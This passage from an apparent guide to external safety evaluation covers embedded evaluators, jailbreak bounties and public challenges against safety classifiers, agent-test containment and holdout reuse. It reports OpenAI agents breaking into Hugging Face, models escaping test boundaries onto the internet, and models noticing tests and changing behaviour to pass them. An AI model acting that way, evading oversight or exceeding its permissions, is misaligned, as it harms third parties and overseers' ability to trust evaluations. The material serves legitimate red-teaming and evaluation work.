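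The payment terms are better. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in cash, free use of its models or both, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results, so assessors aren't paid to report favorable ones. But the hope of being invited to test the next model can still influence them, even if they take no money. Rewards for each break are a separate arrangement because they pay testers for finding failures.

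### The embedded evaluators of 2026

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a company for weeks or months, with some of the access its employees have. The idea gained support after July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves over long periods) broke into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine its internal records. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than human researchers'.

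Apollo Research argued in September that testing a model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It called for outside evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's. By then Anthropic had pledged to embed outside evaluators, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On 29 September both companies signed a White House document that includes a voluntary promise to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

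Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak, its main technical contact for METR's investigation, wrote that the company said it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He called the stated reasons a pretext. Wang warned that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups could be next, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

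OpenAI denies this. It said publicly that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a significant breach of trust. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a further statement to the *Wall Street Journal*, in which OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed the mishandling. The company added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter and remained committed to outside evaluators.

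The public statements don't settle who is right, but they show a risk that a host company can reduce by writing down beforehand which employees may talk to the testers, what they may share, and whom to ask when they are unsure. Without written rules, employees have to guess, and they will tell testers as little as possible.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements differ a good deal.

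Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team is to find out whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees the team may speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the magazine's account of these limits largely agrees with what the evaluators published.

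The Apollo publication terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* are more favourable than those in the 2025 excerpts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It may, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

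Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and office space. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff for the pilot and decides on every request for more access. OpenAI may also request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, which should at least show readers where the assessment has gaps. A board committee that oversees safety will receive the unredacted findings.

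METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on an agreement about scope. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the arrangement is closer to consulting than to an independent check. thezvi cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire and that Goodfire turned it down.

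Nobody has shown that these arrangements meet the September pledge, and two of the evaluators have said they do not. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", and Apollo considers the terms too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). All three dismissed researchers think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

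OpenAI responds that it developed the procedures with input from the assessors to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It adds that the field has no standard for this yet, calls this a first phase, and plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027. thezvi thinks the work is valuable and the partners are credible, but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That seems right. A pilot can be worth doing and still fall well short of the promise that preceded it, and the final reports should be judged by the questions they answer.

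### Testers nobody invited

Testers whom the developer did not choose are free to test things it would rather they didn't. They also behave much like attackers. A chemistry teacher who tries to get past a chatbot's safety filter out of concern for her pupils may be breaking the terms of use, and the company could close her account or threaten to sue. These risks probably discourage careful people from testing or reporting what they find, but don't stop criminals.

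In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues ask AI developers to commit to a legal safe harbour, which protects good-faith safety research from legal reprisal, and a technical one, which protects it from account suspensions. Testers need the technical one too because a promise not to sue would be of limited use if the company suspended their accounts.

Account bans slow attackers down, and the company would lose that delay if it exempted everyone who claimed to be a good-faith researcher, because attackers can claim that too. It could instead attach conditions to the exemption, such as registering the account first, reporting successful attacks privately, leaving other users' data alone and not publishing dangerous answers. A university or another outside body could handle the registration so that the company doesn't choose its own critics.

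For now, uninvited testers depend largely on each company's terms and goodwill. Hurel and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that strict access rules had limited where and how independent researchers could do meaningful tests. Invited evaluators also have few legal rights. NPR found no law requiring outside evaluation, and the EU's AI Act only recommends it for large developers. Uninvited testers should read the terms first, record every attempt and, if possible, get written permission.

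### Containing tests of agents

Testing an agent can itself cause harm, because an agent can do more than show a bad answer on the tester's screen. If the chemistry company let its chatbot order laboratory supplies, a successful attack during the test might place an order with a real supplier, causing part of the harm the test was meant to measure.

This has already happened with more capable systems. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet and gone beyond the intended boundaries during outside cyber tests, including one run by AISI. The testers were using configurations with reduced safeguards, which OpenAI pointed out do not reflect ordinary use. But evaluators need those configurations to learn what a model can do, so containment matters most in the most informative tests.

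The contract should name who builds the test environment and who checks, before the test starts, that it is closed off. Testers can replace the supplier, the email accounts and the payment system with copies, and use logins that work nowhere else. Someone with the authority to stop the agent has to watch while it runs. The two sides should also agree on who will warn an outside organisation if the agent reaches it anyway.

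An agent confined to copies of real systems may detect that it is being tested, for example because a fake supplier has only three products. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about models becoming more aware of tests and changing their behaviour to pass them. Testers should make the copies as convincing as they can and then report how the test environment differed from the real one. Connecting the agent to real systems would make the test more realistic, but it would put at risk people who never agreed to take part.

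### Matching the arrangement to the purpose

The right arrangement depends on what the company or its readers need to find out. The entries in the table below are starting points for a contract.

| Purpose | Testers | Access | Terms to insist on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out whether an ordinary user can defeat the filter | Outsiders whose skills match the threat model, chosen by someone outside the filter team | An ordinary account on the release version | Fixed hours and a fixed version; publication whatever the result |
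| Find as many holes as possible before launch | Specialists from a firm or a non-profit | Reasoning traces, filter settings and design documents | Pay that doesn't depend on a clean result; time to repair and retest |
| Learn how much protection the filter adds | A government institute or a specialist evaluator | Versions with the filter off and with refusals removed | Secure devices, expiring logins and a private route for dangerous findings |
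| Support a public safety claim | Evaluators with no other business with the company | The final configuration, for 20 business days or more | Evaluators control the text; listed grounds for redaction; disclosure of every test commissioned |
| Check safeguards during training and internal use | Embedded evaluators | Training versions, monitoring records and staff | A written list of who may share what; a right to report refused requests |
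| Test an agent that can act | A team with experience of isolated test environments | The full agent, connected only to copies of outside services | A named person who can stop the test; a plan for warning anyone affected |
| Catch problems nobody expected after release | Academics and uninvited researchers | The public product | A published promise not to sue or ban people who follow the rules |

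## Inviting outsiders to break the mechanism

Once it has a written claim and signed contracts, the chemistry company can let people attack its filter. It can hire a small *commissioned red team*, run a *closed bounty* in which vetted people compete for prizes, or hold an *open public challenge* that anyone can enter. A hired team can work from the filter's design documents, which the company is unlikely to publish. A public challenge brings in people the company would not have thought to hire.

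### From recruiting to closing

The steps are much the same in each case, but the company has less control over them as it admits more people.

| Step | Commissioned red team | Closed bounty | Open public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Pick a few specialists who match the threat model | Take applications and select on skill, available time and ethics | Admit anyone with an account, and advertise widely |
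| Briefing | Explain the filter, its suspected weak points and the report format | Send written rules and an outline of the design | Publish short rules, including what to do with a dangerous answer |
| Target tasks | Questions from the threat model, plus time to explore | A fixed set of questions | A fixed set, often in levels |
| Feedback | Live, including the filter's own scores | Which answers passed, with a limited number of retries | An automatic pass or fail |
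| Rewards | A fee for time, perhaps with a bonus | A prize that grows with the number of questions answered | Prizes for the first success, or for every success |
| Checking | Company and testers reproduce each break together | Staff retrieve the logged conversation and grade it again | Software grades everything; people check possible winners |
| Duplicates | Testers share a log | Staff group reports by weakness and pay under a rule set in advance | The same, with time stamps to settle who was first |
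| Closing | Agreed hours end; testers hand over their records | A fixed date; staff finish grading and end special access | A fixed date; the company publishes the outcome |

Ahmad and colleagues suggest briefing red-teamers on what the model can do, its safeguards, the most important risks and how to use the interface. They ask for findings in a fixed format, usually with the prompt, the answer, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reason for it. The interface also affects what testers find. An API suits people who write scripts, while the ordinary product shows what a customer would get.

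The company should count duplicates before it discards them, because the overlap between teams helps estimate how many weaknesses remain. Suppose two teams work separately, one finds ten weaknesses, the other finds eight, and six of these are the same. If all weaknesses were equally easy to find, the total would be about 10 × 8 / 6, or 13, and the teams would already have found 12 of them. If they had only one in common, the estimate would be 80. Some weaknesses are harder to find than others, so this method usually underestimates the total, but a small overlap is still a clear sign that many remain.

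### A commissioned red team at OpenAI

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had four private firms look for universal jailbreaks for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the firms used a connection that behaved like the product but also showed them the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and, immediately after each attempt, how the filters had classified it. If a candidate jailbreak worked on several examples, OpenAI tried it on longer tasks, because a jailbreak is less useful to an attacker if the model can't finish the job.

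The firms had worked with OpenAI through many launches, so they didn't have to learn the system from scratch. But regular testers may come to share the developer's idea of where the weak points are. OpenAI says it dealt with everything the firms found before launch.

The UK's AISI tested the safeguards over several rounds, with similar access. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. So even if a company has repaired every reported jailbreak, an expert team could soon find another.

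### Anthropic's first bounty

Few companies have described a closed bounty in as much detail as Anthropic did for its first test of Constitutional Classifiers. These are two filters, one that checks users' requests and one that checks the model's answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. It ran the bounty through HackerOne, a bug bounty company, and advertised early access to the unreleased system and rewards of up to $15,000.

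In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, most of whom had tried to jailbreak models before. An Anthropic model scored most applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics. The team estimates that 183 people were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the filters at least three times.

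The participants had two months and an outline of the system's design. They had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had chosen questions that revealed nothing dangerous. An answer passed if an automated grader gave it at least half as many points as an average answer from a helpful-only model. The reward for a report rose with the number of questions answered. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. They never saw the exact scores.

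To check reports, Anthropic required the ID of each message. If a report passed on at least two questions, staff used these IDs to retrieve the original conversations and grade them again. Of 113 reports, HackerOne's staff rejected 17 as not applicable. Anthropic removed nine more for attacking the wrong subject and two that later versions had replaced, which left 85.

None of them answered all ten questions, even at half the detail. Nine reports answered more than six at that level. When the team required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all reports combined. Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys.

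The team used the surveys and usage logs to estimate how many hours participants spent. It divided the logs into blocks of time, counted every block in which a participant sent a request, and chose the block length that best matched the hours reported by 69 people. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The team acknowledges that people may have overstated their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

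The bounty's clean result came from a prototype that was far too strict for ordinary use. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this, and a later version refused far less, but the bounty did not test that version.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the investigation traced it to a software error that let up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) through after the output filter had flagged an answer. The team did not count this against the classifiers, which is fair if the claim is only about the classifiers. A claim about the whole system would have to count it, because the user still received the text.

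The grader was another weak point. Many of the best-scoring answers were not much practical help, and the team concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than the filters. The choice of questions also mattered a good deal. Participants succeeded on the hardest question in only four reports and on the easiest in more than 30, so a company could make its filter look better or worse by picking different questions.

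The software developer Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. He has a point. The bounty did pay for partial success, and the paper reports it, but the headline claim leaves it out, which matters most for harms that need only a few answers.

### The public challenge of February 2025

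Anthropic then opened a demonstration version to everyone from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours. All 339 passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who tried but passed none.

Anthropic offered no prize until the third day, when it promised $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another entry borderline universal, because the participant had fed in parts of an answer and adapted the method for some questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety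 Defenses to the Test* says that the remaining two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

Too much changed between the two tests to conclude that the public is better at this than vetted experts. The challenge used different classifiers, fewer questions and a narrower subject. An automatic grader also told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could learn this only by trying to follow the instructions. The total effort was probably similar, though, since the challenge's 3,700 hours falls inside the interval for the first bounty.

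The timing is more informative. If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it could have announced that hundreds of people had failed to break the system. Two days later, someone found a universal jailbreak. Likewise, nobody can tell from the first bounty's clean result alone how much longer it would have lasted.

The automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if regraded. It regraded the work of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth. This was sensible, because a grading error there could have denied someone a prize.

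### How later programmes compare

Anthropic kept using bounties, offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It also has a standing bounty on released systems, which its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes partly as a legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public.

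OpenAI has kept its biology bounties closed. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited vetted specialists and other applicants to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes for GPT-5. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions from ten to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward.

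Gray Swan, a security company that had earlier tested prototypes of Anthropic's classifiers, runs prize contests on a platform called the Arena. It relaunched its contest for AI agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Researchers on Nasr's team also held such a contest among human attackers for their study of twelve defences.

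| Programme | Form | Reward | Length | Target | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first bounty | By application | Up to $15,000 a report | Two months | Ten questions, prototype classifiers | Detailed paper; no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Open to all | $10,000 and $20,000; $55,000 paid | One week | Eight chemical weapons questions | Online account; four passed, one with a universal jailbreak |
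| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Vetted, confidential | $25,000 for one universal jailbreak; $10,000 for several jailbreaks together | Testing from 29 July 2025 | Ten biology and chemistry questions | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Vetted, confidential | The same | Testing from 16 September 2025 | Ten biology and chemistry questions | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Vetted, confidential | $25,000, later $50,000 | Applications from 23 April 2026; testing to 27 July | Five biology questions | None in the announcements |
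| OpenAI, from GPT-5.6 | Vetted, confidential | $50,000 | Continuing | A set biosafety challenge | None in the announcement |
| Gray Swan Arena | Prize contest | $300,000 in total | Relaunched October 2026 | Models from leading AI companies | None at the relaunch |

The last column matters most to an outsider. In the 2025 and GPT-5.5 bounties, OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message, so participants couldn't report what happened. OpenAI does not appear to have published the outcomes either. The bounties may well have improved the safeguards, but a reader can't tell from the $25,000 offer whether anyone won the money.

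OpenAI also has a public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, which excludes jailbreaks. Among other things, it pays for prompt injections that take over an agent, provided the attack works at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). This threshold spares staff from investigating flukes, but a system shouldn't be considered safe just because attacks fail more than half the time, since an attacker can keep trying.

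### What the reward is worth per hour

A prize attracts a skilled attacker only if it compares well with her other work. Let *R* be the prize, *h* the hours she expects to spend, *p* her chance of finding a qualifying break in that time, *f* the chance that nobody beats her to it, and *a* the chance that the company accepts the break and pays. Her expected reward per hour is

*pfaR* / *h*

Suppose the chemistry company offers $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. A specialist thinks she has a 20% chance of finding one in 60 hours, a 50% chance of being first if she does, and a 90% chance of getting the money. Her expected reward is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × $25,000 / 60, or $37.50 an hour. If her usual clients pay $125 an hour, she probably won't take part, and the company would have to offer more than $83,000 to attract her. Paying everyone who finds a valid break, instead of only the first,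 would raise her expected reward to $75 an hour.

If the company improves the filter and her chance of success drops to 5%, the same prize is worth about $9 an hour to her. Skilled attackers therefore lose interest as the filter gets stronger, which is when the company most needs them, and the filter may stay unbroken because they have gone elsewhere. A company that wants to keep them has to raise the prize as the filter improves.

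The company could instead pay testers for their time. Twelve testers at $90 an hour for 60 hours would cost $64,800, whatever they found. If the company also offered the $25,000 prize, the specialist's expected income at the original odds would be $127.50 an hour. Combining hourly pay with the prize is better for the company's plan, which needs testers to use all their hours. Testers paid only for their time have less reason to follow up a strange result, since they earn the same either way. Paying only for breaks makes sense when the company wants many people to look and doesn't need to know how hard each of them tried.

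The actual sums were low. Leaving out the survey payments, Anthropic's first bounty paid roughly $20 per estimated hour, and the public challenge paid about $15. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, Schneier (1998) took $125 an hour, in 1998 dollars, as a conservative rate for a competent codebreaker. Many of Anthropic's participants must have had reasons other than money to take part, such as curiosity or reputation. Anthropic published the names of the challenge's winners, which costs a company nothing. If a confidentiality agreement covers all findings, participants can't get that public recognition, so the company has to pay them more to make up for it.

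Developers pay more for other kinds of flaw. OpenAI's general bug bounty now offers up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, more than three times the top biology reward (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Finding those flaws may be harder, but people who are good at both kinds of work will notice the difference in pay.

A break may also be worth more to an attacker who keeps it secret. A contributor to the cypherpunks mailing list pointed out in *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998) that some successful entrants will stay quiet until the product ships and profit then. Vetting removes some of these people, and a larger prize persuades others to report, but a company can't outbid every criminal.

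### Revealing the design and freezing the target

Anthropic gave its bounty participants an outline of the system, and OpenAI showed the GPT-5.6 testers much more. Testers who don't know the design spend their time working out what they are attacking, and many won't bother, although hiding it seems more realistic because a lone attacker doesn't have it either. Schneier lists several ciphers and security systems that researchers broke within months of learning how they worked. Some had been in wide use for years, so the earlier lack of reported breaks was weak evidence that they were strong.

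The chemistry company wants to know whether the filter has holes and how long an ordinary user would need to find one. It could give all its testers an ordinary account but show only half of them the filter's design. If the testers who saw the design break the filter in ten hours and the others fail in 60, the filter has a hole that is hard to find while the design stays secret. The company should repair the hole, but it also has some evidence that an ordinary user would need more than 60 hours to find it.

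Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the public challenge so that every attempt tested the same system. It noted that this made things easier for attackers, because in normal operation it could watch for accounts that repeatedly triggered the filters and update the classifiers when it found a weakness. OpenAI instead made fixes during the GPT-5.6 testing, which improved the product sooner.

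Patching during testing makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a team attacks the chemistry filter for 100 hours a week over five weeks, and the engineers repair it every Friday evening. The company can advertise 500 hours of testing, but nobody has attacked the version it releases. It should patch between rounds, then freeze the filter for a last round and base its claim on that round. If the claim depends on staff responding quickly to attacks, those staff should work as they normally would during the last round, and the report should record every change they make.

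### Schneier's objection to contests

Schneier argues that surviving a contest is no reason to trust a product. He first objects that the rules are usually unfair, because the sponsor withholds the design and decides what counts as a break, whereas real attackers can use whatever they like. In the 1980s, the designers of the FEAL cipher offered a prize for recovering the text of an encrypted file. Nobody won it, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly and now agree that it was badly flawed.

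He also objects that nobody controls the analysis. Ten people who work 100 hours each may all try the same things, and they may not be competent. Anthropic's vetting partly addresses this, but its estimate of 4,720 hours doesn't show how much of the work overlapped. Finally, he argues that the prizes are too small. At $125 an hour, $10,000 pays for two weeks of work, which he considers too little even to read through the code, and an entrant may get nothing.

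The best reply starts from an exception Schneier himself makes, a contest he ran for Twofish, a cipher he helped design. The contest offered $10,000 for the best criticism by an outsider. The design was public, and entrants didn't need to find a particular kind of break. An AI company can copy some of this by explaining its filter, paying for partial breaks and hiring competent people for their time. The bounties described above don't meet his standard because they set fixed questions and don't publish the full design.

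His argument is also aimed at contests that nobody wins. When somebody wins, as in February 2025, the company learns about a real weakness, even if the rules were imperfect or the other entrants weren't any good. Even without a winner, the sponsor may learn what attackers can currently do. Another reply on the mailing list, also titled *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), mentions this interest.

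Schneier would rather rely on years of published analysis by experts, and for a cipher that is clearly better. A chatbot filter is rarely studied for that long, because the company replaces it along with the model. Its likely attackers also include untrained people with ordinary accounts, whose attacks a public challenge simulates fairly well. So the chemistry company has good reason to hold a contest. If nobody wins, it should publish the size of the prize and how much effort entrants spent, and it should not call the filter unbreakable.

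## Held-out and adaptive evaluation

A contest takes months to organise, but the chemistry company may change its filter every few weeks, so it needs a test it can repeat on each new version. The test can be held-out, adaptive, both or neither, and each combination supports a different conclusion.

| | Attacks fixed in advance | Attacks revised in response to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The filter team made or saw the attacks | A nightly run of known jailbreaks. Shows whether old faults have come back | The team attacks its own filter. Finds faults early, but misses whatever the team doesn't think of |
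| The filter team had no part in the attacks | A secret set of questions. Shows whether the filter copes with new examples of known attacks | A separate team attacks the finished filter. Shows whether it survives an attacker who learns |

Anthropic's automated test of its Constitutional Classifiers belongs in the bottom left cell. After the first bounty, Anthropic trained improved classifiers, based on its Claude 3.5 Haiku model, to block information about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues report that the protected model refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, while the model without classifiers refused only 14%. The classifiers had modest drawbacks. They raised refusals of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The gap in refusal rates is good evidence that the classifiers added a lot of protection against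 those jailbreak attempts. But the attempts were fixed, and Anthropic ran the test itself. A real attacker can study the few attempts that succeed and build on them, as entrants did in the public challenge of February 2025.

### What to hold out and who keeps it

The company can hold out cases, attack types or attackers. Suppose it combines 400 dangerous questions with ten known jailbreak techniques and sets aside half the questions. The filter will have been trained on all ten techniques, so a good score shows only that it recognises them when the question is new. If the company instead sets aside every example of two techniques, the score gives some evidence of how the filter handles unfamiliar techniques, although the same people chose all ten. Holding out attackers is the most demanding option, because newcomers may try attacks that nobody put on the list.

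The word "held-out" in a report can mean any of these. Anthropic trained its classifiers partly on attacks that a model generated from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. How well the 95% figure applies to new techniques therefore depends on how much the test attempts differed from those descriptions.

Someone outside the filter team should keep the secret questions, run each version of the filter on them and return only the result. They should also log every request, since the number of requests affects how the final score should be interpreted. OpenAI warns of contamination, where test tasks or close variants appear in a model's training data, or an agent finds them by browsing during the test. It recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

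### How repeated use spoils a secret test

A secret test can become unreliable even if nobody on the filter team reads a question, because every score reveals a little about the questions. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that a score on held-out data is a fair estimate only if the system is independent of that data. Once a team changes its system because of a score, the system is no longer independent. Hardt is mainly concerned with machine learning competitions, but he also mentions benchmarks that a company uses repeatedly to test improvements before deployment, as the chemistry company does.

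Suppose the filter's true attack success rate is 10% and the secret set has *n* = 200 questions, with one attempt at each. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so the standard error of the measured rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percentage points. One version will usually score somewhere between 8% and 12%. Now suppose the engineers try 50 variants, all equally weak, whose scores vary independently, and keep the one with the lowest score. The lowest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.25 standard errors below the mean, so the best-looking variant should show about

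10% − 2.25 × 2.1% ≈ 5.2%

(An exact calculation with whole numbers of breaks gives 5.5%.) The company could announce in good faith that it had halved the attack success rate, even though all 50 variants were equally effective.

In practice, similar variants fail on many of the same questions, which makes the effect smaller. A larger test set also reduces it. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.7 points, and the best of 50 variants should show about 8.5%.

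Held-out scores can become even less reliable if engineers use them to decide what to build next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studied this problem in competition leaderboards. Picking the luckiest of *k* entries produces an error that grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*), where *n* is the number of test examples. Combining information from all *k* scores can produce an error that grows as √(*k* / *n*). Going from 50 scores to 5,000 multiplies the first error by about 1.5 and the second by 10.

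Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how easily reusing held-out data can inflate measured accuracy, even when the analyst doesn't mean to cheat. They simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a simulated coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. The analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then built a classifier from 500 of them. It appeared to be over 63% accurate on the same held-out examples.

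### Making a secret test last

The easiest remedy is to use the test less often. Suppose the custodian passes any version with ten or fewer breaks, a break rate of at most 5%. A filter with a true break rate of 10% would pass by luck about 0.8% of the time. If the engineers try five variants with that true rate, the chance that at least one passes is 4%. If they try 50, it is 33%.

The custodian in this example says only "pass" or "fail", so those figures also show that coarse feedback isn't enough by itself. Coarse feedback does stop engineers from chasing small differences between scores. Dwork and colleagues show that if all the feedback so far fits into *b* bits, the chance of a misleading result is at most 2^*b* times what it would be on a fresh test, because the feedback can have taken at most 2^*b* different forms. Fifty exact scores could carry hundreds of bits, which makes the bound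 useless, whereas a few yes-or-no answers carry only a few bits.

Their *reusable holdout* is a program that stands between the engineers and the secret data. It works as follows:

1. The engineers measure something on data they are free to examine, for example a 4% attack success rate on their own questions.
2. The program measures the same thing on the secret questions and compares the two figures, adding some random noise to the comparison.
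3. If the figures are close, the program returns the engineers' own 4%. They learn only that the secret data roughly agrees.
4. If the figures are far apart, the program returns the secret figure with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

In the coin-toss simulation, this prevented the false 63% result. In theory, the number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the secret set, as long as the engineers' figures are badly wrong only a limited number of times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies that condition as the method's main limit, because the number of badly wrong figures it can handle grows only with the square of the set's size.

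The theorem of Dwork and colleagues requires about five million secret cases for 50 queries, a margin of five percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one. They say that the settings in the proof aren't intended for direct use, and their own experiment used looser ones. A company with 200 questions can still copy the method by revealing little and limiting disagreements, but it can't claim the theorem's guarantee.

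Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. The custodian reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. For example, lower scores are better for the chemistry filter, and its first version might score 10%. With a margin of two points, if the second version scores 9%, the custodian reports 10% again. If the third scores 6%, the custodian reports 6%. A variant of the Ladder sets the margin automatically, using the standard error of the difference between the two filter versions.

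The Ladder's error grows at most as (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3), up to a constant, however the participant chooses the entries. In a simulated attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers, the ordinary scoring method became badly biased, while the Ladder's scores stayed close to the true ones. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a competition on the website Kaggle. The rankings hardly changed, but there had been little overfitting in that competition. Repeated testing sometimes does less harm than the theory allows, and Blum and Hardt suggest one reason is that people who only check whether their latest entry is clearly better than their last are more or less using the Ladder already.

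Participants can weaken the Ladder by using several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The chemistry company should therefore keep one Ladder for the whole company rather than one for each engineer.

None of this would stop the custodian from reporting the lucky 5% from the earlier example, because it beats 10% by more than the margin. The Ladder limits how much engineers can learn from small fluctuations, but it can't distinguish luck from improvement in a set of 200 questions. The company needs fresh questions for the figure it publishes. It could write another 200, keep them secret and use them once, on the version it plans to release. The lucky variant should then score about 10% again. Kaggle does something similar when it ranks final entries on data it did not use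 for the public scores.

Even a test set kept perfectly secret has a limit, because the theory assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test cases, but an attacker looks for cases that the filter gets wrong.

### Running an adaptive evaluation

To find out how well the filter stops such an attacker, the company has to let someone attack it and learn from the results. A reasonable procedure has seven steps.

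1. The company freezes the filter and records its exact version and settings.
2. A separate team, with no part in building the filter, receives its design and any known weaknesses.
3. The team practises on open questions. Its targets for the real test are questions that neither it nor the filter team has used before.
4. After each attempt the team sees the result and may revise its method. The report states what it saw, since a filter's internal score is far more helpful than a refusal message.
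5. The team makes the same effort against the chatbot without the filter, revising its attacks there too.
6. For each question the team records the attempts, hours and money it had spent before the first break.
7. The company plots the share of questions broken against effort.

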